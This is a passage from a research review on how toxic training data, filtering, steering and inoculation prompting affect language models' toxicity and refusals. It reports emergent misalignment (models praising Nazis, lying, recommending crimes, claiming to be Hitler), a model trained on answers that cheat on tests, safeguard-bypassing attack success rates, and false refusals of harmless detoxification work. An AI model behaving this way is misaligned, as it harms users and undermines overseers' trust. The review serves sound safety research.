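The opposite filter, which deleted the least toxic 8% of the data, gave the best results on every identification test. A smaller dataset can't explain why toxicity filtering made identification worse, because a separate filter for writing quality removed more than half the data and improved identification. However, Perspective API both selected the documents and scored the models' output, so the fall in toxic writing may partly reflect quirks in how that program scores text.

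Toxic text also appears in sources that developers want to keep. Books in the Pile, another large collection, were unusually profane and sexually explicit, but they also scored highly for writing quality. When Longpre and colleagues left the books out of the training data, the model's toxic output fell by 6.2% and its performance at identifying toxic text fell by 1.3%.

Filters can also delete harmless text. The original version of C4 left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that this filter had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including harmless pages about gay and lesbian people. The remaining pages contain less of what these groups write about themselves, which could make a model trained on them more likely to refuse harmless requests about these groups. The *International AI Safety Report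 2026* still lists cultural bias among the difficulties of filtering.

### Why rare concepts are harder to steer

Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) asked whether developers should deliberately add toxic text to the training data. They started from Lee and colleagues' finding that preference training leaves a model's toxic components in place but keeps them inactive. They reasoned that if later training can't delete the concept of toxicity, it might help if the model learned that concept well, because a clearly represented concept is easier to suppress.

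Their argument depends on how a model fits many concepts into a limited space. An activation with 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model needs many more concepts than that. Some directions must therefore overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of A = the largest value of |a · b| over all other concepts B,

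where a · b is the cosine between the directions of A and B. For example, three concepts in a space of two dimensions can spread out evenly, with 60 degrees between their lines, and each then has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20 degrees of each other, the third can be 80 degrees from both. Its entanglement falls to 0.17, while theirs rises to 0.94.

When two features are entangled, steering one also changes the other. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Subtracting one unit of toxicity also subtracts 0.8 units of informality, so the model's text becomes stiffer as well as more polite. With an overlap of 0.1, the same correction would hardly affect its tone.

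Rare concepts tend to be more entangled because training reduces the model's average error. If an overlap causes one unit of error whenever a concept comes up, it adds 0.1 to the average for a concept that appears in one sentence out of ten, but only 0.0001 for a concept that appears in one sentence out of 10,000. Keeping the common concept separate therefore reduces the average error more.

Li and colleagues checked this by training a tiny model, whose activations had only four numbers, on 12 repeating sequences of symbols, four of them rarer than the rest. As they made the rare sequences more common, the entanglement of those sequences dropped sharply towards the average for the others, about 0.8. This supports the general claim about frequency, but the sequences had no meaning, so the test could not show that toxicity behaves the same way.

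### Adding 4chan to the training data

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained language models with one billion parameters on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestrained and often hateful discussion. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%. They trained two models at each level.

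More 4chan text made the models steadily better at identifying toxic statements but hardly affected their general knowledge. Among models trained on the same total amount of text, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test rose from 31.2% with no 4chan posts to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the 25% model than for the clean one, but the 25% model had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and steering works best on those heads.

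They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They gave each model 3,000 passages from ToxiGen, let it continue them and scored the continuations with Perspective API from 0 to 100. To check for damage, they measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, where a lower loss is better:

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
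|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised training | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score by about 5 points and the 4chan model's by 33, while barely worsening its language. Preference training, which developers use far more than steering, also worked much better on the 4chan model. After supervised training, the difference between the two models was under 2 points.

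Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model but damaged its language. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is about the difference between choosing among 14 equally likely tokens and choosing among 25. But the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model even when their losses were similar. With medium steering, it had a toxicity score of 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering scored 19.82 at a loss of 2.88.

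Above 10% 4chan text, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. After preference training, the toxicity score was lowest at 15% (26.88) and rose to 29.34 at 20%. Perhaps additional toxic text eventually does little to improve how well the model represents toxicity while still strengthening its tendency to write toxic text. Li and colleagues don't recommend a percentage and think developers would have to find the best one by experiment.

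### Continuing a passage is not refusing a request

Li and colleagues measured how toxic the models' continuations were, but did not test whether the models refused requests. A model that continues a toxic passage politely might still write a racist tirade if a user asked for one, and the results in the table would be the same.

The closest test to refusal used 200 harmful requests and an automated attack on the models' safeguards. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The latter difference, 92 successes against 77, could easily be chance. Strong steering also did the most damage to the model's language, which could itself explain the difference.

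The comparison has other weaknesses. The models with 4chan text were trained on more text overall. Posts on 4chan also differ from ordinary web pages in slang, length and subject, so part of the benefit may have come from variety. A third set of models trained on friendly but equally informal forum posts would have helped separate these effects. Still, the improvements after weak steering and preference training are large. They answer a question that Wolf and colleagues' theorem could not settle without experiments, by showing that, at least for toxic continuations, toxicity was easier to suppress in models that represented it more clearly.

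### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, measured the share of harmful requests that a model answered, which is a much closer measure of refusal. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They had another model rewrite much of the harmful text with an explanation of the harm, instead of deleting all of it. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and how racism led to the lynching.

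All the models then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and at that point they answered almost none of them. The differences appeared only after further training on school mathematics problems. Such training contains nothing harmful, but it often weakens refusal. Each row below the second adds something to the row above it:

| Text the model first learned from | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
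|---|---|
| All web text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such things are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made refusal slightly less durable. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The result counts against the idea that less exposure means safer refusals, but the increase of 5 percentage points is modest. Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons made a larger difference, and none of them requires the model to read the original harmful text. The steps also don't show what adding the refusals and lessons to unfiltered text would have done.

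Labeling harmful text helped further. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker into harmful training text, then had the software avoid continuations that the model predicted would contain the marker. The share of harmful requests the model answered fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only in later training.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, compared models that began training on the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before any instruction training, the models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe. Under ordinary text generation, the safest models were those that began training on the added material after 20% or 60%.

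Harmful and harmless text were easiest to tell apart in the activations of models trained on the extra material from the start. But these models were the safest only when the software used the warning markers during generation. This is a problem for a simple version of Li and colleagues' argument, because a clearer internal representation of harm did not by itself make the models behave more safely.

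### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filtering worked much better when researchers removed specialised knowledge instead of toxic text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) deleted documents about potentially dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter, a list of keywords, removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of this knowledge, but kept their general abilities.

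The protection also lasted. The researchers trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had deleted, and the models still did not match the unfiltered one. Less than a tenth as much training had defeated safeguards that were added after the main training. Further training on harmless text restored none of the knowledge, whereas training on mathematics problems had weakened refusal in Maini and colleagues' models.

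Later work has made the protection's durability less certain. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show that the filtered models' apparent advantage can disappear under a different test of relearning. They also prove that a model's lack of information does not by itself guarantee that it will relearn that information slowly.

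*Deep Ignorance* also has limits as evidence about refusal. The models were not chatbots, and the tests measured whether they knew facts, not whether they would decline a request. A model without the facts might comply and get everything wrong. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. This weakness of filtering would be even greater for hate speech, because anyone who wants a tirade can easily supply the slurs and stereotypes.

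### Missing knowledge or a suppressed tendency?

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for the conflicting results. Some harmful abilities depend on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. If a developer deletes those documents, the model can't easily work out the facts from the rest. Toxic writing and willingness to help with harmful requests are general tendencies that don't depend on precise facts, so filtering can't withhold everything a model needs to develop them. The model may also have to understand these tendencies to resist them.

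The racist tirade fits this account well, because news reports and history books about racism contain most of the material needed to write one. In the 4chan experiment, the clean model was trained on almost no toxic text, yet its untreated continuations scored 41.40, only about 8 points below those of the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Filtering reduced the model's tendency to write toxic text but did not come close to removing its ability to do so.

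O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than the unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

The explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing experiments that differ in more than subject. *Deep Ignorance* tested what larger models knew, while *Safety Pretraining* tested what smaller models would do. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers had removed knowledge from a model and then measured its refusals.

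### Can a model refuse what it knows nothing about?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it from the training data. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole medical documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases. They then taught the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others.

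The model that had never seen the medical words refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals elsewhere. Its ignorance may therefore have made refusal easier to learn. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That would not work for hate speech, because insults and the names of ethnic groups also appear in plenty of harmless text. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' distinction.

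However, the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so the method of filtering can matter as much as the subject. The filtered models were also worse at telling one area of medicine from another. Apparently, a model can learn to refuse requests about a whole field it knows nothing about, but not to distinguish between requests within that field. Most of the difficulty with hate speech is in making such distinctions, for instance between a tirade and a history lesson that quotes one.

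### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

Filtering the training data does not always keep a model safe, even when the danger lies in factual knowledge. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world in which imaginary drugs cause good or bad effects. They counted saying what a drug does as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but counted naming a drug that would cause a given injury as harmful. They trained small models on text about this world and taught them to refuse the harmful questions.

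| Training text | Harmful answers under pressure | Harmful answers after harmless retraining | Correct answers to safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.60% | 43.20% | 73.46% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.00% | 62.00% | not given |
| All mention of injuries deleted | near zero | near zero | 53.89% |
| Harmful statements deleted, safety labels added | 7.60% | 2.20% | 75.00% |

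A model that has read that a drug causes an injury can reverse the statement and name a drug that would cause the injury. To prevent this, the researchers had to delete so much training data that the model could no longer answer many ordinary questions. Whether filtering works therefore depends on how easily a model can reconstruct the missing material from what remains, which should be very easy for most hateful text.

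Rewriting did worse than deletion here, the opposite of what Maini and colleagues found. In the artificial world, a statement rewritten as a warning still names the drug, which is the fact a harmful answer needs. A rewritten account of a lynching contains no comparable information.

Image generators have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained without any unsafe pictures still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Images are a different medium, but ordinary words should be at least as easy to recombine.

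### Labels and explanations

If resisting harmful text requires understanding it, labelling such text should help more than deleting it. *Beyond Safe Data* tested this outside the artificial world on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after roughly every hundred words of training text. They followed each "unsafe" label with a marker that ends the text, so the model learned both to judge text and to stop when it was unsafe.

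This model detected 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that saw such verdicts only in later training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. It also gave fewer harmful answers under pressure, and the advantage held from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Like Chua and colleagues' HARC, the method connects recognition of harm to refusal, but from the beginning of training. The method failed when outsiders controlled both the retraining and how the model generated text. In that case, the model answered 79.5% of harmful requests after retraining on harmful examples.

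Text about good behaviour can help too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes adding safety-related text near the end of the main training. After identical later training, these models' refusals had eroded less than those of models trained on ordinary web text instead. On one set of harmful requests, the measure of erosion was 35.7, compared with 51.2 for the models trained on web text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behaviour more than just deleting discussion of badly behaved ones.

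None of these studies shows that models need raw abusive text. Labelled, rewritten or explanatory text may give a model most of the understanding it needs. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting the training text to clean it substantially reduced toxic output, but the cleaned text sometimes lost its sarcasm and emotional force. A model that learned only from such text might be worse at recognising sarcastic hate.

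### What a test on a large model would need

The 4chan models had one billion parameters, and companies now offer far larger models. Size could weaken the effect, because larger models have longer activation vectors and so more room to represent rare concepts separately. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large, sufficiently trained models benefit from text that filters would reject as poor. That study tested text quality rather than toxicity, so it is only a reason to doubt that results from small models apply to large ones.

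It is also unclear whether the share of toxic text or the total amount matters. Li and colleagues' 10% model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. If a commercial model were trained on 10 trillion tokens and only 0.1% of them were toxic, that would still be 10 billion toxic tokens. The model may then have learned the concept of toxicity as well as it can, and adding more toxic text would only make it more toxic. A test on large models would have to vary the share and the total separately.

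The experiment would also need more than a clean and a toxic version of the model. Researchers should train other copies on the same toxic text with labels, a rewritten version of it, or informal but friendly forum posts, keeping the total amount of text equal. After identical safety training, they would test refusal and recognition immediately and after further harmless training, since that is when the differences appeared in *Safety Pretraining*. The recognition tests should include hateful text that avoids slurs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 3%, the researchers would need about 3,800 different requests per copy, even ignoring variation between training runs.

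The main obstacle to the test is the computation it requires. By a common rule of thumb, the computation needed to train a model is proportional to its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need nearly 50,000 times as much as one of the 4chan models, and the test requires several such models.

The experiment would take less compute if every copy started from the same partly trained model and only the last stretch of training text varied. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varying that last stretch was enough to affect refusals. But if the shared model had been trained on ordinary web text, every copy's training data would include some abuse. The experiment could then test whether more toxic text helps, but not whether a model trained on none would be safer.

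## Does training a model to write toxic text on request weaken its refusals?

A company might want a chatbot that can write a convincing bigot for a novelist, or realistic abuse for testing a moderation filter. It could get one by training a finished chatbot on examples of toxic answers. These examples present abuse as the right answer to a user, whereas the model only learned to predict the abuse in its original training text.

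Extensive training in writing abuse on request could make a model behave worse in general and refuse less. But if every abusive answer in the training data follows an open request for abuse, the model may instead learn to write abuse only for users who ask for it. Even then, it would no longer refuse those requests.

### How narrow training can spread

The best evidence for spreading is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and published a further account in *Nature* in 2026. The original experiment, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations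 unrelated to code. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, a forum post about follow-up work, adds "rampant sexism" to the list. A model can therefore produce hateful text even when the new training data contains none.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) evaluated more than a million responses and found emergent misalignment consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It also found that models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could preserve the skill without the misalignment. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad advice, so the size threshold probably depends on the data.

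Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They split its activations into about 2.1 million simpler features and checked which became more active after training on bad advice. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it give malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it made them behave better.

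Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character would give bad car advice, so making that character more prominent helps the model predict the bad advice in the new data. But such a character would also recommend robbing a bank, and one model did recommend this when a user needed money quickly. If this explanation is right, training on hateful text could be especially risky, since it is even more typical of such characters than bad car advice.

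### Broad malice is not the same as compliance

A model can comply with harmful requests without being malicious in general. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. It scored 7% on their test of misalignment because of failures in a few narrow areas, but it showed no general malice. After training on bad advice, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. The lack of refusal training therefore didn't cause broad misalignment by itself, and in this experiment it didn't make the effect of the bad advice worse. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning on a different model, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it, so refusal and broad misalignment are not fully independent.

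Orgad and colleagues found a similar separation with their pruning method. They identified the weights that supported bad advice in one of three areas (medicine, extreme sports or personal finance) and pruned them from the original model before training it on bad advice. Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three chatbots and all three areas. Pruning the weights identified from one area usually also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

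The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as the unpruned ones, so pruning mainly stopped it from spreading to other topics. For example, both versions of one model learned to give risky financial advice. When a user said they were bored, the unpruned version recommended street racing at night, while the pruned one suggested daydreaming about big changes in life.

Pruning the weights for harmful answers was much less effective, reducing emergent misalignment only occasionally and by a smaller amount. This suggests that writing harmful text on request and becoming broadly malicious are mostly distinct problems, perhaps with some weights in common. A developer who trains a chatbot on abusive text would therefore have to test for both, because a chatbot that still gives kind answers to bored users might no longer refuse to write a racist tirade.

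### Training on swearing

Few experiments train models specifically on offensive language. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small one. The author trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 encyclopedia-style answers, rewritten to include frequent swearing but meant to stay accurate and helpful. The prompts did not ask for swearing, so the model learned it as a default.

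Another model then rated the trained model's answers to open-ended questions. It gave many answers very low scores, but it marked down swearing even when instructed not to. The author therefore read the 75 lowest-rated answers and judged only 10 clearly malicious. A comparison model trained on the same kind of answers without the swearing gave no malicious ones. The author thought all 75 answers could have come from the sort of person who swears a lot, which fits the idea that models adopt a character.

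This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and relies mostly on one person's judgement. The experiment also didn't test whether the model refused harmful requests less often. Still, it suggests that offensive style alone can spread a little, though much less than the automatic ratings implied.

Any test of refusal would also need a comparison with harmless training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, and then sent them harmful requests. When a Mistral model did not refuse, its responses were more toxic on average than before the training, and the most toxic ones were even worse. If a model behaves worse after training on abusive text, part of the change may therefore come from the extra training, regardless of its content.

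### Asking for the bad behaviour openly

Betley and colleagues' original work on insecure code also gave the first sign that a request can keep a trained habit from spreading to other situations. In one version of the training data, the answers were the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suggested that an open request explains the insecure code without implying that the model has bad intentions.

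Two teams turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. When people later use the model without that instruction, it should show little of the behaviour.

In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When they added an instruction to always speak Spanish during training, the model learned to use capitals fairly often but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction accounted for the Spanish, so the model didn't adopt it as a habit.

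The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added an instruction to three sets of training data, including the insecure code, telling the model that it was malicious and evil. The trained models still showed the behaviour they were trained on but were much less misaligned elsewhere. The instruction had to describe the problem, as one worded much like a successful instruction but with no mention of flawed code did not help.

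### Why the request changes what the model learns

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the training data less surprising. Suppose a model can give only two replies to a post, one civil and one abusive, and the training data contains the abusive one. If the model gives the abusive reply a probability of p, training pushes the log-odds of that reply upwards with a strength proportional to

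1 − p.

If p is 0.02 without a request and a request for abuse raises it to 0.80, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.20. With the request, the model already gives the reply a high probability, so training on that reply changes the model little.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers. They also examined preventative steering, which adds the direction for a trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The model's evil score was 91.9 out of 100 after ordinary training, 31.5 with inoculation and 37.5 with preventative steering.

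Inoculation reduced the loss on the evil answers, as Tan and colleagues' account predicts, and nearly eliminated the push along the model's evil direction. Grant and colleagues found that the cosine between the push and that direction was 0.0145 with neutral instructions and 0.0023 with instructions to be evil. Preventative steering reversed the push, although it could increase the loss.

When the researchers controlled the direction of the push, the model learned more or less of the trait, as expected, so the push does matter. But inoculation's protection remained intact when they removed the push entirely, so the smaller push must be only part of the explanation.

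Alternatively, the model may tie the bad behaviour to whatever instruction was present. Random and neutral instructions barely helped, which counts against this as the main explanation. But much of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the general instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training, so context plays some part.

Grant and colleagues also found two limits to inoculation. It can block harmless habits along with the harmful one. When the evil answers were all in capitals, an ordinarily trained model wrote 99% of its text in capitals, but an inoculated one wrote only 55%. Inoculation is also much better at preventing a trait than at removing one. In models that were already somewhat evil, single instructions lowered the score by an average of only 8.7 points from 34.3, while preventative steering lowered it to 2.1. A chatbot that has already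 learned to be abusive by default would probably need something other than inoculation.

### Abusive replies from Reddit

The second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method on real abuse in their own *Inoculation Prompting*. They took 24,000 posts and replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B to write them. They wanted the model to learn the persuasion without the abuse. An automatic moderation tool from OpenAI, which scores harassment from 0 to 1, gave the training replies an average score of 0.362.

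Their baseline was Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, a method Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It leaves the training prompts unchanged and adds a safety instruction only when people use the finished model. The comparison therefore tests whether requesting the abuse during training works better than asking for good behaviour afterwards.

Requesting abusive replies during training worked better. Four of the five instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried reduced harassment relative to the baseline and made replies slightly more persuasive. Strongly worded requests for mean and disrespectful replies helped most. The instruction that failed was to write a reply that would set off a moderation tool, perhaps because the model hadn't learned what such a reply would look like. In general, the more abuse an instruction produced before training, the better it protected the model (correlation 0.69).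 This fits the explanation above, since a request the model can follow makes the abusive reply less surprising.

The method has drawbacks even here. Early tests suggested that it works less well as training continues. When Wichers and colleagues used it on Reddit replies that were not toxic, the model became worse at following instructions.

### Unprompted toxicity and toxicity on request

The main Reddit result is about unprompted toxicity, which is how abusive a model is when nobody has asked for abuse, while refusal is a response to someone asking for it. If p(x) is the chance of harmful output on request x, training can change p(x) for one of these kinds of request without changing it for the other.

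Suppose a model writes abusive replies to 25% of ordinary posts, and to 60% of posts when the user asks for cruelty. If training lowers the rate on ordinary posts to 5% and leaves the rate on request at 60%, most users will see much less abuse, but someone who wants a racist tirade will get one as often as before. The rate on request could even rise to 90%, because the training has taught the model when to be cruel.

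Wichers and colleagues ran two tests and found no evidence that inoculation made the Reddit model more compliant. When they asked for a mean reply, the inoculated model was less abusive than the one trained without inoculation. They also sent both kinds of model general harmful requests, and the StrongREJECT scores of the answers did not differ significantly.

It did not make the model's refusals firmer either. Qwen-2-7B was a base model with no safety training, so it probably refused few requests to begin with. Both groups of models had also learned from the same abusive replies, so comparing them can't show whether learning from abuse weakened refusal. A lower harassment score when a user asks for a mean reply may only mean that the insults are milder.

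In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained several models on programming answers that cheated on tests. After inoculation, Qwen 2.5 7B cheated more when asked to and complied with more of the general harmful requests than it did without inoculation. Two other models complied slightly less. Inoculation can make a model better behaved by default but more obedient to bad requests, and it is hard to predict which models this will affect.

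### Harmless instructions that bring the behaviour back

A model trained to produce harmful output on request can also misbehave without being asked when a prompt resembles its training requests. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment that trains models on insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a classroom setting similar to the one in training. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

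They found the same pattern after inoculation. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of responses when asked its name in the same unusual format as the 90 answers. They then inoculated it with an instruction to play an unexpected character. In nine of ten training runs, the inoculated model almost never said it was Hitler when no such instruction was present.

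With the instruction restored, though, the model said it was Hitler nearly every time, more often than without inoculation. Some versions did so even when told never to play an unexpected character. The model seems to have reacted more to the general form of the instruction than to its meaning. The results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction caused problems only when the later wording was very close to the original.

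Mixing bad examples with good ones has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A chatbot trained to write abuse for a novelist's villains might likewise pass ordinary tests but become abusive when a user mentions a story.

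### A request that users cannot type

Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). The method's obvious weakness is that the instruction is in plain English, so any user can bring back the behaviour by typing it or something similar.

Africa and Holmes trained a model with an invented token in place of the English instruction. They first added the token to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, until the token stood for that trait. After training, they deleted the token, so the software can't produce it from anything a user types.

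Inoculating with the invented token worked well against emergent misalignment. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, a Qwen model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the original instruction. For a model inoculated with the invented token, the figure was 0.1%. None of about 1,040 typed instructions brought that model's activations close to those that the token produced.

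However, the reckless answers returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back. They conclude that the method hides a trait without deleting it, which they consider useful for abilities that a developer wants to keep for trusted users. Anyone with both the model's weights and the token can undo the protection. A rival method, GRAFT, stores what the model learns from flagged examples in separate weights and then deletes those weights. It usually left less of the bad behaviour, but it could also remove good behaviour learned from the same examples.

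The invented token did not work for harassment. Africa and Holmes trained three recent models on the abusive Reddit replies and measured harassment with and without a request for a mean reply. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and both kinds of inoculation also included civil examples.

| Model and test | Before training | No inoculation | English instruction | Invented token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
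| Qwen, asked to be mean | 59 | 60.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, asked to be mean | 13 | 59.2 | 24.8 | 54.2 |
| OLMo, asked to be mean | 65 | 81.8 | 26.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen, not asked | not given | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemma, not asked | not given | 22.8 | 19.5 | 20.2 |
| OLMo, not asked | not given | 8.8 | 20.3 | 19.7 |

Deleting the token prevents only the abuse that the token triggers. The English instruction in this case was a request to be mean, which Qwen and OLMo already followed before any training on abuse, so they don't need the token to write a mean reply. Inoculation reduced even unprompted harassment only slightly, and in OLMo both kinds of inoculation made it worse.

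The most direct evidence on whether training on abuse weakens a model's restraint comes from Gemma, which wrote little harassment before training, even when asked. Training on the abusive replies without inoculation raised its harassment score on such requests from 13 to 59, while training with the English instruction raised it only to about 25. Openly requesting abuse during training therefore seems to have prevented much of the increase, but not all of it.

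In Qwen and OLMo, training with the English instruction lowered harassment on request to well below its original level. The three models started far apart but ended within two points of one another, and each was only slightly more abusive when asked than when not asked. They may have learned from the Reddit replies roughly how rude a mean reply should be, and written replies of that kind. A polite refusal and a polite answer both score close to zero on harassment, so the score can't show whether this happened or the models became firmer in refusing.

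## Can a model work with hateful text and still refuse to write it?

A moderator may paste a racist post into a chatbot and ask which rule the post breaks. The moderator isn't asking the model to write hateful text, so a model could help and still refuse every request for a racist tirade. But models sometimes refuse harmless tasks because of the text involved, and researchers disagree about when a model should refuse such tasks.

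### Which tasks need hateful output?

People have many legitimate reasons to give a model hateful text, and some tasks require the model to write more of it than others:

| Task | What the model writes | Hateful text in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | A label, perhaps with an explanation | None, or a short quotation |
| Rewriting abuse as civil speech | A polite version | None |
| Historical study | A summary or analysis of a source | Quotations only |
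| Translation | The same text in another language | Yes, but the user supplied the content |
| Fiction | Dialogue for a bigoted character | Yes, new |
| Test data for detectors | Hateful and harmless examples | Yes, new and often in bulk |

A model only has to recognize hateful text to moderate it. Rewriting the text to remove the abuse also requires the model to work out what else the writer meant, but the output is harmless.

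To translate hateful text accurately, a model must be able to write equally hateful text in another language. For example, a court deciding whether a message is a threat needs a translation as threatening as the original. A model that could no longer write such text might make the translation too mild.

Novelists and people who test hate speech detectors need new hateful text. Testers can take some of it from collections of real posts, but these collections soon lack the latest slang, and they cover many languages poorly.

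### Refusing to make abuse polite

In January 2026, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, studied detoxification, which means rewriting hateful text politely while keeping its meaning. Their definition of a false refusal separates the instruction from the text it applies to. For a prompt x and a response y, t(x) is 1 if the text is toxic, g(x) is 1 if the instruction is unacceptable (for example, an instruction to endorse hate), and r(y) is 1 if the response is a refusal. A false refusal is any case where

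g(x) = 0 and r(y) = 1.

The condition doesn't include t(x), so toxic text is never a reason to refuse by itself.

The researchers gave nine models about 47,000 toxic English texts from three collections, with a plain instruction to detoxify each one. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Another model labelled the responses, and it counted a response as a refusal even when the tested model rewrote the text but added moral advice. Some of the counted refusals therefore still gave the user what they wanted.

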